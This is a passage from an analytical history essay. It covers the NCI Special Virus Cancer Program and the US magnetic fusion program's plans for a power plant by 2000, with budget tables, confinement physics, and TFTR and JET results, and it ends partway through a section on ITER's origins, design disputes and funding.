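A chart in the program's 1967 progress report obscured its assumption that a virus caused human leukemia. The chart laid out eight steps that every vaccine supposedly goes through, from collecting material to mass vaccination, and showed how far each disease had come. Polio had taken 58 years to get a vaccine, measles 34 and mouse leukemia 15. Work on human leukemia had barely started, and dotted lines marked the discoveries still to come. Endicott told Congress that leukemia research was where polio research had been twenty years before its vaccine. But doctors had known for decades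 that polio was infectious, while no one had yet shown that a virus caused human leukemia, which the chart treated as just the second or third step.

Baker's planners could have used their decision points to ask whether the virus existed at all. Instead, when one line of work gave a negative result, they moved to another, and it is hard to see what result would have made them stop. Rauscher, then the program's coordinator, told the Baltimore Sun that a leukemia vaccine was five to seven years away.

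By the end of the 1960s, contractors had linked viruses to cancer in 85 species of animals but had no solid evidence in humans. In response, Robert Huebner, a virologist who ran one of the program's largest branches, and his colleague George Todaro proposed that viruses had long ago inserted cancer-causing genes, which they called oncogenes, into the DNA of animals and people. The viruses they had in mind store their genes as RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. The inserted genes would then pass from parent to child, silent until radiation, a chemical or chance switched one on. That would explain why nobody could find a virus in human tumors. It also let Huebner keep the viral theory without finding a virus, which should have worried people more than it did, but other scientists could at least test the new idea by looking for the genes.

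In 1971, contractors announced three candidate human cancer viruses, two of them in the same month. Rivals in the program quickly concluded that the first was a mouse virus contaminating the cells. Researchers had grown the second in cats, and it turned out to be a cat virus. In his Science report *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971), Nicholas Wade found that the program had no agreed minimum standard for announcing a human cancer virus.

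### The Zinder review

Wade also found that the program's outside reviewers were mostly its own contractors. Of the nine members of Huebner's panel, two worked for NCI and six held contracts from the program, worth between $33,000 and $800,000. Members who voted against a contract had to justify it in writing, while abstentions counted with the majority. Most of Wade's sources would not give their names, and many said they feared losing their funding. Spiegelman, who reportedly had doubts about a crash effort, held an $800,000 contract.

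In 1973 NCI's advisory board asked for a review. Watson, who had joined the board, proposed Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, to lead it. According to Scheffler, Zinder set out to cut the contracts while keeping the money for cancer research, and wrote in a note to himself that succeeding would probably be his biggest contribution to science.

His committee reported in March 1974 that the program "seems to have become an end in itself." The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* reports that in fiscal 1972 the program spent $42 million on 131 contracts, while NCI's ordinary virology grants came to $7 million and the whole NIH spent about $58 million on grants for cancer-related virology. The committee thought the total was reasonable but that too few scientists were getting it. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees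 that reviewed their own contracts. Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee blamed for some of the poor research. Good scientists outside the program sometimes could not get its materials.

Zinder's committee thought a viral cause "probable" for some human cancers and said most scientists agreed. It wanted to keep the program's supply of viruses, cells and animals, along with the large screening projects that ordinary grants would never fund. But it proposed ending every contract within three years, making contractors compete for new ones, and having a majority of scientists from outside NCI on the review groups.

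The advisory board endorsed the findings, but NCI's staff objected. In a reply preserved by the Cancer History Project (1974), they pointed out that the contracts supported 2,290 people, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year. They also argued that an agency can't give scientists contract money to spend on their own ideas, because the law provides grants for that. This was a fair point about procedure, but it did not explain why basic research needed contracts at all. The staff also claimed that the program had "never considered" the virus problem easy to solve, which is hard to believe because they had promised a vaccine within seven years.

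NCI changed how it reviewed contracts but did not make the deeper cuts. It set up a committee of outside scientists to advise on priorities and a 60-member pool to judge proposals, with outsiders in the majority at every meeting. The board members overseeing the changes did not recommend fewer contracts, and one complained that Zinder's group had barely looked at the program's scientific progress. Contract spending peaked in 1974 but did not fall for several years, so the common story that Zinder killed the program is mostly wrong.

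### Reverse transcriptase and the origin of oncogenes

Biologists in the 1960s generally believed that genetic information passed from DNA to RNA and not back. From 1964, Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin argued that Rous's chicken virus, whose genes are RNA, must leave a DNA copy of them in the cells it infects. In 1970 Temin and David Baltimore of MIT separately found the enzyme that makes the copy, reverse transcriptase. Viruses that use it this way are now called retroviruses.

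Ordinary NCI grants paid for Temin's work, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases paid for Baltimore's. But Baltimore couldn't grow enough virus himself, so he asked Todaro, who had gone to the same college, and the program sent him mouse virus worth almost $1 million. Scheffler thinks Baltimore could have done the work without it, but more slowly. Baltimore didn't mention this help when he told Congress in 1971 that grants could have paid for many of the successes in cancer virus research.

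The program then supplied other laboratories with $4.5 million worth of virus for work on the enzyme. Its officials told Wade that this had let the laboratories do ten years' work in about one. A leading scientist in the field said the supply of virus was the reason "all this terrible work appeared in the last year."

In 1976, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, at the University of California, San Francisco, tested Huebner's theory with Dominique Stehelin and others, using the gene that lets Rous's virus cause tumors. They made DNA copies of the virus's genes and removed everything that matched a mutant strain that could not cause tumors. This left a probe for the cancer gene alone, which stuck to the DNA of healthy chickens. It also stuck to the DNA of other birds, but less tightly the more distantly they were related to chickens, as expected of a gene that birds inherited from a common ancestor.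 Huebner was right that normal cells carry oncogenes but wrong that they came from viruses, because the virus had picked up the gene from a bird. Radiation or chemicals could damage the cell's own version with no virus involved.

Bishop and Varmus, who won the Nobel Prize in 1989, had grants from NCI and the American Cancer Society and a contract from the virus program. In an abstract that MIT carries, Scheffler and Natalie Aviles argue that the program directly helped to overturn its own viral theory. I think the program's supplies and money mattered more than Huebner's theory, because Temin and others had already made the Rous virus a good system for studying cancer genes.

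### Human retroviruses and HIV

In 1980, two years after the program ended, Robert Gallo's laboratory at NCI reported the first human retrovirus, now called HTLV-1, which causes a leukemia. The founders had been right that a human leukemia virus existed, but this leukemia is a rare disease of adults, found mainly in places such as southern Japan and the Caribbean, and is unrelated to the childhood leukemia that frightened Niles. NCI's in-house budget paid for the discovery, but Gallo said that a program contract had earlier let him hire researchers and get more space.

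Doctors first described AIDS in 1981. A team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris isolated the virus in 1983, Gallo's laboratory showed in 1984 that it caused the disease, and a blood test was on sale in 1985. Both groups knew to look for reverse transcriptase in infected cells, which would have been impossible before 1970. French institutions paid for the Paris work, and NCI paid for Gallo's. Baker says that the virus programs provided the basis for the discovery of AIDS. That is too strong, because doctors treating patients noticed the disease. Better support for Baker comes from Stephen O'Brien, an NCI geneticist, who said that money from the virus program had made it possible to recognize that AIDS was viral.

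### The vaccines

The first vaccine against a virus that causes cancer came from outside the program. In the 1960s Baruch Blumberg, at a cancer institute in Philadelphia, was studying inherited differences in blood proteins when he found a protein that turned out to belong to the hepatitis B virus. NIH grants, some from NCI, and the state of Pennsylvania supported his work. Merck developed the vaccine, which regulators approved in 1981 to prevent hepatitis. At the time, studies in Taiwan were establishing how strongly the virus was linked to liver cancer.

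The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine has a closer connection to the program. In the 1980s Harald zur Hausen, working in Germany with German public money, showed that certain types of the virus cause cervical cancer. He had trained in the Philadelphia laboratory of Werner and Gertrude Henle, which the program supported generously. In 1970 Werner Henle asked the program to send zur Hausen $4,000 worth of radioactive material for his work on detecting viral DNA, and zur Hausen later used similar methods on papillomaviruses. Douglas Lowy and John Schiller at NCI then helped show that the virus's outer protein forms empty shells that trigger immunity. In 2017 Lowy credited that work to NCI's in-house research, according to The Cancer Letter. Researchers in Australia and elsewhere also contributed, and drug companies paid for most of the large trials before the first approval in 2006.

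### Was the payoff an accident?

The program produced no vaccine, and the childhood leukemia it set out to prevent turned out not to be the kind of viral disease a vaccine could stop. Critics usually describe the program as a failure with lucky side effects, but that is less accurate for its theory that viruses cause human cancer. Scheffler estimates that viruses cause nearly one in six cancers worldwide, though estimates that high usually include cancers caused by a stomach bacterium. Epstein-Barr, one of the human cancer viruses, was on the program's list from the beginning, but proving its role took decades, and early planning could not have shortened that work to Rauscher's seven years.

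The second half of the charge is too simple. Endicott and Baker deliberately built a supply of standard viruses, cells and animals to help other scientists work faster, and it did. Even the program's critics wanted to keep that supply. Endicott and Baker did not foresee that those scientists would find the cause of most cancers in the cell's own genes. Watson, who had been one of the harshest critics, wrote to NCI's director in 1982 that the program's reputation as a failure was an "unfair public misconception".

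It is harder to say whether the program was worth the money. Scheffler puts the cost of the virus programs at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the Human Genome Project. That figure probably includes other cancer virus research at NCI, because the program's fiscal 1972 budget of $49 million comes to under $300 million in 2017 prices, and fifteen years at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion. Huebner claimed that the program sped up discovery 10 to 20 times. One insider told Wade that grants could have paid for the same work at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Neither man offered evidence for his number, and both had an interest in the answer. The best available test is the discovery of reverse transcriptase. The program probably saved Baltimore some months, but Temin found the enzyme without its help.

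## The US magnetic fusion program and its plan for a power plant by 2000

Fusion researchers knew that the reaction they wanted was possible, while the managers of the cancer virus program could not be sure that the virus they wanted existed. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, powers the Sun, and American weapons designers set off a fusion explosion in 1952. But nobody knew how to run the reaction steadily in a machine and get back more energy than the machine put in. In 1976 federal planners estimated the cost of several routes to a demonstration power plant, and in 1980 Congress set the turn of the century as the target date. No such plant exists yet, and people who worked on the program disagree about whether a lack of money or the difficulty of the physics held it back.

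### Temperature, density and confinement time

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Seawater contains plenty of deuterium. Tritium barely exists in nature, so a power plant would have to make its own by bombarding lithium with neutrons. When the two nuclei fuse, they form helium and a neutron, which carries about 80 percent of the energy released.

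Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at great speed, so the fuel must be extremely hot. A reactor needs a temperature of about 180 million degrees Fahrenheit (100 million Celsius), according to GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a review by Congress's auditors. While keeping the fuel that hot, it must also hold about 300 trillion particles in each cubic centimeter, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the density of air, for at least a second.

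At these temperatures electrons come off their atoms, and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of charged particles. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so magnets can keep a plasma away from the walls of its container. Physicists measure how well the magnets do this with the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the power leaking out of it. A plasma that stores 10 megajoules and leaks 10 megawatts has a confinement time of one second.

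Density (*n*) and confinement time (*τ*) can make up for each other. Fusion power grows as *n*², because adding nuclei also gives each one more nuclei to hit, while heat loss grows only as *n*/*τ*. A plasma can keep itself hot when *an*² = *bn*/*τ*, or *nτ* = *b*/*a*, where *a* and *b* depend on the fuel and its temperature. GAO's figures put this product at about 3 × 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimeter. A plasma with a tenth of the density would also keep itself hot if it held its heat ten times longer. Every other fuel needs a product at least ten times higher.

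The usual measure of a fusion experiment is its gain, *Q*, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. At *Q* = 1, called breakeven, the two are equal. The helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy and stay in the magnetic field, where they heat the plasma. At *Q* = 5 they supply as much heat as the outside heaters. At ignition they supply enough that the operators can turn the heaters off. A power plant would need a *Q* well above 5, since it also has to run its magnets and pumps and still have electricity to sell.

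### Secret work and the Soviet tokamak

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began fusion research in secret around 1950. Scientists sketched most of the basic approaches in that decade, using well-known electromagnetic theory and nuclear physics, according to Stephen Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). Dean chaired the group that drew up the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that people would control fusion within two decades.

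Plasma was much harder to confine than researchers had hoped. It bent and escaped from the magnetic field, and even when it stayed in place, it lost heat far faster than collisions between particles could explain. In January 1958, British scientists announced that a ring-shaped machine called ZETA had probably produced controlled fusion. They withdrew the claim within months, after finding that the neutrons they had detected did not come from a uniformly hot plasma. Later that year the three governments declassified their work, which Dean attributes to the difficulty of the problem.

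The tokamak, a Soviet design, changed the outlook. It is a ring-shaped chamber with large magnet coils that make a magnetic field running the long way around the ring. A current through the plasma makes a second field running the short way around. The combined field lines spiral around the ring, which stops the particles from drifting steadily to one side and hitting the wall. The current also heats the plasma, as it would heat a wire.

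In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees Celsius and held its heat many times longer than Western machines. Western physicists doubted the measurements, so a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969. Electrons scatter laser light, and hotter electrons spread it over a wider range of wavelengths. The British readings confirmed the Soviet ones. Princeton then converted its main machine, a different ring-shaped design called a stellarator, into a tokamak.

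### The oil crisis and a $100 million limit

In 1970, American magnetic fusion was still a basic research program costing about $30 million a year, according to *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999). Robert Conn, an engineer who began working on fusion around then, says the 1973 oil embargo changed this almost at once. The government wanted energy independence and asked the researchers, "What can you deliver, and on what timetable?" By the end of the decade, the budget was above $300 million.

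At the end of December 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission called the program's leaders to Washington. It wanted a machine that would cost no more than $100 million and show fusion's potential. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a tokamak that would ignite, but it would clearly cost far more than the limit, and it was a long way from anything the existing experiments had shown. Princeton proposed a cheaper machine that would fire beams of fast atoms into a plasma, where many of them would fuse before they slowed down. The plasma would not need to be as hot or as well confined, so the machine could aim for breakeven without getting near ignition.

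Princeton's proposal became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR). Its price rose to $314 million, though Conn estimated that the dollar lost about half its value during construction. The choice was reasonable under the limit, but it meant the country's largest fusion experiment would not test the self-heating plasma a power plant needs.

### Five paths to a power plant

In July 1976 the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the fusion work, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The agency's planners knew that others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they described five possible programs, which they called Logics.

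| Logic | Approach | Demonstration plant | Cost from fiscal 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research to build understanding | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Slow growth, with new projects waiting for money | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | "Aggressive", with many problems tackled at once | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | "Accelerated", with money a secondary concern | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
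| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners' summary figure was roughly $15 billion. Going faster saved money up to a point, because a slower program has to pay its scientists and run its laboratories for more years. These operating costs came to $10.1 billion in Logic II and $8.3 billion in Logic IV. Only Logic V cost much more, because it called for building far more machines at the same time. The planners warned that if Congress kept to Logic I, "a practical fusion power system might never be built."

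The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. TFTR would start in 1981. Work on a machine that would reach or approach ignition would begin in 1979 and finish in 1985, and an experimental power reactor would follow in 1991. Construction of the demonstration plant would start that year, so its designers would have almost no experience with the experimental reactor.

The plan favored the tokamak but also funded two other families of machine. Magnetic mirrors are tubes with strong magnets at each end that reflect particles back toward the middle. Pinches squeeze the plasma with a sudden magnetic pulse. Like the Manhattan Project, the plan paid for several candidates, but over twenty years. It also set review dates, with the tokamak's in 1979. Reviewers would rate the physics and the engineering "good", "fair" or "poor". The tokamak plant would run in 1995 in the optimistic case and in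 2005 in the pessimistic one. If the ratings were poor, the plan set no date for the plant and called for a reassessment in 1982.

The planners listed 21 areas of work, four in physics and the rest in engineering and technology. That count understates the size of the physics problem. Existing tokamaks had reached roughly 10 to 25 million degrees Celsius, and a reactor needed over 100 million. The particle beams then heating them delivered about 0.3 megawatts, while a reactor might need about 100. The planners admitted that they needed new experiments to learn how heat escaped from larger, hotter plasmas. They also expected that they could upgrade each tokamak as results came in, mainly by adding heating power.

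### "Rather than technical barriers"

The next results were encouraging, and in 1978 a tokamak called the Princeton Large Torus used particle beams to reach about 60 million degrees Celsius. In 1979 the Department of Energy, which had absorbed the agency behind the 1976 plan, told a House committee that a demonstration plant would cost about $12 billion in 1981 dollars whether it opened in 1995 or 2000. Opening in 1995 would require more than $1 billion in the peak year, compared with about $700 million for opening in 2000.

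Mike McCormack, a Democratic congressman from Washington State, introduced a bill to speed up the magnetic fusion program. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980), the Department of Energy objected that the bill was unrealistically ambitious because it required a large engineering test facility by 1987. A review panel under Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories proposed a more modest machine. Congress passed a compromise, the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980), which President Jimmy Carter signed on 7 October.

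Congress declared in the Act's seventh finding that progress in fusion was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". It wanted an engineering device running by 1990 and a demonstration plant operating "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The engineering device had to produce at least a burning plasma, in which fusion reactions supply much of the heat. The demonstration plant would not have to compete on price with other sources of electricity.

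Congress said that to get there, the budget had to rise by 25 percent in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983 and double within seven years. But the Act provided no money for this and left each year's amount to later legislation, as with the cancer program.

Congress also contradicted itself slightly. A few paragraphs after the finding on funds, it told the Secretary of Energy to speed up research wherever "the lack of knowledge limits magnetic fusion energy systems." Anyone could have cited that instruction to argue that the science was still open.

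### What the program got

The government never implemented the Act, as Dean says. He also calls it a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort that wrote the 1976 plan into law, but Congress never promised as much money as Logic III required. GAO calculated that the Act implied funding of $616 million for fiscal 1983. In 1978 dollars that is about $430 million, or less than $500 million if Congress meant the increases to come on top of inflation. Logic III called for $715 million that year.

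The program received $466 million in fiscal 1983, 24 percent below the Act's level. President Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, a few months after Carter signed the Act, and his administration wanted the government to support long-term research and leave demonstration projects to industry. Oil prices then fell, and the sense of crisis faded. This table compares the budget with two of the planners' paths, adjusting later dollars for general inflation.

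| Fiscal year | Logic III (1978 dollars) | Logic II (1978 dollars) | Actual budget | Actual in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | $451 million | about $330 million |
| 1983 | $715 million | $389 million | $466 million | about $325 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | $613 million | $318 million | about $175 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $600 million | $365 million | about $180 million |
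| 1997 | $703 million | $582 million | $225 million | about $105 million |

Even around its peak, the program's funding was less than half of what Logic III required. It was also below the level for Logic II, the slowest path with a target date, so by the planners' own description the country was on Logic I.

In 1983 the department told GAO that it would build neither the engineering device nor the demonstration plant. It planned instead to build one intermediate reactor, after which industry could judge whether fusion was worth commercializing. The Electric Power Research Institute's fusion manager and other industry representatives replied that companies would not risk large sums until someone had built a working prototype. The department had also missed the Act's January 1982 deadline for a management plan, which it only began writing that month.

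The cuts fell heavily on work that the tokamaks didn't need immediately. The department halted construction of a machine for testing how materials withstand fusion neutrons. That machine would have produced the necessary data in three to five years. The director of the department's Office of Energy Research told GAO that the smaller machine at Livermore, in California, would take 500 to 2,000 years.

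Livermore also had the best-known abandoned machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, which was the largest of the mirror machines. The department had promised to bring mirrors up to the tokamak's level before it chose between them, but by early 1982 mirrors were about three years behind. In 1986 the department finished the facility, at a cost of close to $400 million, and mothballed it without running an experiment. Conn explains that the department could not afford to operate both this machine and TFTR, and that smaller mirror machines were performing below expectations. The department had already turned down a large pinch experiment because the results were poor. A program with several candidates is supposed to drop weak ones this way, before it finishes a machine as large as the mirror facility.

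In 1987 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that to meet its fusion goals, the country would have to spend considerably more than the $340 million a year it was then budgeting, according to Porro's *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*. The office recommended much closer collaboration with other countries, and the United States was already joining what became ITER, an international tokamak project. In 1990 another committee recommended a domestic tokamak to study ignition, a budget of $620 million by fiscal 1996 and a demonstration plant by 2025. Congress funded neither the tokamak nor the larger budget.

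In 1996 Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, criticized the program as a "40-year, $14 billion" effort that ignored budget realities, according to AIP's *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996). His total isn't directly comparable to the $15 billion in the 1976 plan, because it included spending since the 1950s and the dollar had lost half its value since 1978. Congress cut the budget by a third that year and told the department to concentrate on science without a schedule. The government then dropped its target date for a power plant.

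### Heating made confinement worse

While the budget was falling, physicists discovered that the finding about technical barriers was wrong in at least one important respect.

The tokamaks of the 1970s got most of their heat from the plasma's own current. Confinement improved as experimenters made the plasma denser and larger, and it was natural to project that improvement forward. Around 1980, laboratories in the United States and Germany began adding several megawatts of heat from particle beams, and confinement time went down. Robert Goldston of Princeton fitted the results in 1984 and found that confinement time fell roughly as one over the square root of the heating power.

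This matters more than it may seem to. The heat stored in a plasma is the heating power *P* multiplied by the confinement time. If confinement time stayed constant, doubling the heating would double the stored heat. At reactor temperatures fusion power grows roughly as the square of the stored heat, so it would quadruple, and *Q* would double. But if confinement time falls as 1/√*P*, then:

- stored heat grows as *P* × 1/√*P* = √*P*
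- fusion power grows as (√*P*)² = *P*
- *Q*, which is fusion power divided by *P*, does not change.

Adding heaters to a given tokamak could therefore increase its fusion power but bring it no closer to breakeven. The planners of 1976 had expected to upgrade their machines mainly in this way. To raise *Q*, designers now needed a bigger machine, a larger plasma current or a stronger magnetic field, all of which cost more.

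The cause was turbulence, small swirls in the plasma that carry heat outward and grow stronger with extra heating. Physicists knew in 1976 that something like this was happening but couldn't calculate it. They didn't understand the principles involved, whereas the program's other gaps were mostly in methods and materials.

In February 1982, Fritz Wagner and his colleagues made a lucky discovery on ASDEX, a German tokamak near Munich. When they raised the beam power past a threshold, the edge of the plasma abruptly began to hold heat much better, and the confinement time roughly doubled. No theory had predicted this. Physicists called the new state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode, and the ordinary one the low-confinement mode. At the same heating power, twice the confinement time means twice the stored heat and about four times the fusion power.

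Confinement in H-mode started from a higher level but still worsened as heating rose, and the plasma's edge tended to release bursts of heat that could damage the walls. ASDEX could reach H-mode partly because it had a divertor, an arrangement of magnetic fields that steers escaping plasma into a separate chamber. TFTR's designers had not included a divertor, but later machines had them, and ITER's design depends on H-mode.

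### TFTR and JET

TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half after the 1976 plan's date. The department expected breakeven in 1986. That year Princeton's physicists found a way to improve confinement without a divertor, by cleaning the walls so that less cold gas got into the plasma. They did not use a full mixture of deuterium and tritium until December 1993.

The Joint European Torus (JET), in England, was larger and could reach H-mode. It ran from 1983 to the end of 2023. The table gives both machines' best results with deuterium and tritium.

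| Machine | Year | Fusion power | Heating power | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | 1994 | 10.7 MW, briefly | about 40 MW | 0.27 |
| JET | 1997 | 16.1 MW, briefly | about 24 MW | 0.67 |
| JET | 2023 | 11.6 MW, averaged over 6 seconds | 35 MW | 0.33 |

JET's 2023 shot produced 69.3 megajoules, more energy than any other tokamak experiment, but a lower *Q* than its short burst of 1997. No tokamak has reached breakeven with deuterium-tritium fuel. Dean says that TFTR, JET and a Japanese tokamak all "approximated" it, which overstates their results, especially TFTR's. The Japanese tokamak never used tritium, and its operators calculated the *Q* they would have had with it.

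These were still great achievements. In 1976 no tokamak plasma had exceeded about a quarter of the temperature a reactor needs, and by the mid-1990s TFTR had reached several times the temperature needed. But breakeven was supposed to be the first of four steps, and TFTR got about a quarter of the way there, roughly eight years late.

### Never funded, or not ready?

Dean is the clearest advocate of the view that fusion failed for lack of money. The plan depended on a sequence of machines, and the United States built only the first, so it is hard to say that the plan failed. Dean thinks that if the government had paid for the ignition tokamak that the 1990 committee wanted, a magnetic machine would probably have achieved ignition by 2004, when he was writing. Conn argues that the big rises and falls in the program's budget always followed outside events, such as the oil embargo or a summit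 meeting, rather than scientific results, and that success never produced more than small increases.

Dean chaired the planning group and Conn sat on the Buchsbaum panel, which favored expansion, so both men have a stake in this. Their facts about the budget are still accurate.

John Holdren, who began his career as a plasma physicist and later became President Obama's science adviser, thinks the problems after breakeven are not much easier than breakeven itself (*Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy*, Belfer Center, 2024). Neutrons weaken most structural metals quickly and make them radioactive, and a reactor would have to breed and contain large amounts of tritium. In his January 2026 update, he says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

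Holdren also calculates that JET used about 70 times as much electricity as it could have generated. Its 2023 shot made 11.6 megawatts of fusion power, which could have yielded about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the whole machine was drawing about 500 megawatts. The comparison shows that *Q* = 1 would not mean a working power plant. It is less useful as a measure of the physics, because JET's copper magnets used enormous amounts of power, and a reactor would use superconducting magnets that need far less.

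One way to test the Act's finding is to imagine that Congress had fully funded Logic III. The department would have started designing its ignition machine in 1979 and sized it using the hopeful projections of the 1970s. The results on heating came in over the next few years, and H-mode was discovered in 1982, when construction would have been well under way. The machine would very likely have been too small to ignite, and it might not have had the divertor that could have let it ignite anyway.

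Dean's side can reasonably reply that the plan had review points, and that a better-funded program would have found the problems sooner and had money to respond. It could also have built the materials facility. Even a delayed or disappointing ignition machine in the late 1980s would have taught physicists more about self-heating plasmas than they had learned by the end of the century. Some of this can be learned only by building a machine big enough to produce a burning plasma.

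So more money would probably have brought a burning plasma years earlier, but not a demonstration plant by 1998. That date required every machine to work nearly as planned and left no time to learn from one before starting the next. Europe kept JET running for four decades, long after the Americans closed TFTR, and it never reached breakeven. That is only weak evidence that more money would not have been enough, because Europe did not build the next machine on its own either.

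The 1980 finding was true in the narrow sense that money limited how many machines the United States could build, and the program could always have usefully spent far more than it received. But Congress also claimed that there were no technical obstacles, and within two years physicists knew that their main method of improving a tokamak did not raise *Q*.

### How many years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, they collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 about how long fusion would take, separated forecasts of a first demonstration plant from those of a commercial one, and fitted curves to both.

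Takeda and colleagues conclude that forecasts put fusion 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago, and 17.8 years away now. These values match their curve for a demonstration plant. Their curve for commercial power was higher, peaking at 53 years in 2001. Forecasters became more pessimistic through the 1990s, as budgets fell and results came in, and more optimistic after about 2010. Takeda and colleagues link the renewed optimism to new public projects and the arrival of private fusion companies.

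The data are too weak to justify decimal places. The review acknowledges that it was not systematic, and it recorded a 50-year forecast when a writer merely repeated the joke that fusion "has always been 50 years away". It also recorded Dean's history as forecasting a demonstration plant in 20 years, because the history mentions a target date of 2025. But Dean was reporting the 1990 committee's recommendation, which looked 35 years ahead. A straight line through the forecasts shows no statistically significant trend for either kind of plant. The curves fit better, but there are so few points that a handful of optimistic companies can change their shape, and many of the latest forecasts come from people trying to sell a reactor.

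The planners of 1976 allowed 22 years for the aggressive path, assuming they got all the funding they requested. The review's curve implies that forecasters in 2022 expected to wait about 18 years.

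## ITER

ITER is a tokamak that China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together at Cadarache in southern France. It is roughly the burning-plasma machine that American planners had hoped to build alone in the 1980s. Khatchadourian (2014), in *A Star in a Bottle*, expected it to weigh 23,000 tons, more than twice as much as the Eiffel Tower.

ITER's main purpose is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain (*Q*) of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. At that output, helium from the reactions would heat the plasma with 100 megawatts, twice the power of the external heaters. The other two goals, according to ITER (2024), are to show that the systems of an industrial-size fusion machine can work together and, later, to hold a *Q* of at least 5 in steady operation. ITER will not generate electricity.

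In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, says the current plan is to reach a *Q* of 10 in 2044, 59 years after the meeting that started the project.

### From Geneva to Cadarache

President Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva in November 1985. Scientific American's *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy* describes their argument about arms control, but they agreed to develop fusion "for the benefit of all mankind". The timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* starts with that agreement. Europe and Japan joined, and design work began in 1987.

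From 1992, teams in San Diego, Germany and Japan designed a machine that would ignite, with a plasma ring about 8 meters in radius and about 1,500 megawatts of fusion power. It would have cost €10 billion, and in 1998 the United States withdrew over the price.

The remaining partners finished a smaller design in 2001. It cost about half as much, its ring was 6.2 meters in radius, and its target was a *Q* of 10 instead of ignition. The United States came back in 2003, and China and South Korea joined. The partners then deadlocked for 18 months over whether to build in Japan or at Cadarache in France, and chose Cadarache in 2005. India joined, and the seven members founded the ITER Organization by treaty in 2006.

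### The turbulence dispute of 1996

The larger design ran into a serious scientific objection. Its designers had predicted how well the plasma would hold its heat by fitting a formula to measurements from about a dozen tokamaks. In the version they published in 1999, the confinement time *τ* depends mainly on the plasma current *I*, the radius of the ring *R* and the heating power *P*:

*τ* ∝ *I*⁰·⁹ × *R*² / *P*⁰·⁷

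Doubling the radius quadruples the confinement time if nothing else changes, which is why ITER is so big. The full formula gives about 3.7 seconds for the present design. But nobody had derived the formula from theory. It was fitted to data from other machines, and ITER was far outside their range.

William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther of the University of Texas instead built a model from computer simulations of turbulence. In their model, turbulence is very weak until the temperature drops steeply enough between the plasma's center and its edge. Past that threshold, it carries away almost any heat the operators add. The center can then be hotter than the edge only by a roughly fixed factor, so its temperature depends on how hot the edge gets. At the edge temperatures they thought likely, ITER would fall far short of ignition. In December 1996 the journal Science reported their work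 under the headline "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor".

ITER's defenders answered that their formula was based on data from real plasmas, and that nobody could predict the edge temperature well enough to reject the machine. But the model was hard to dismiss because it had reproduced many of the temperatures measured in TFTR, the Princeton tokamak.

In 2000 Andris Dimits of Livermore and his colleagues reported that more complete simulations lost much less heat than the ones behind the Texas model, which had been too pessimistic. The turbulence creates bands of flowing plasma that break up its own swirls, so heavy losses require a steeper drop in temperature. Dorland and Kotschenreuther were still right about the edge, and its temperature remains one of the main uncertainties in predicting ITER's *Q*.

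By then the partners were already shrinking the machine to save money, which changed the question. The Department of Energy's fusion advisory committee, FESAC, had reviewed the full-size design at length, but the United States left the project over its cost. The smaller machine also has an easier target, because a *Q* of 10 needs less confinement than ignition does. Only a burning plasma in ITER can fully test either prediction.

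### Paying in components

Europe, as the host, bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 percent each, but they contribute little of it in cash, according to NEI Magazine. Each member agrees to supply particular parts, hires its own companies to make them and ships them to Cadarache. The ITER Organization has to assemble the machine, but it does not hold the contracts for most of the parts.

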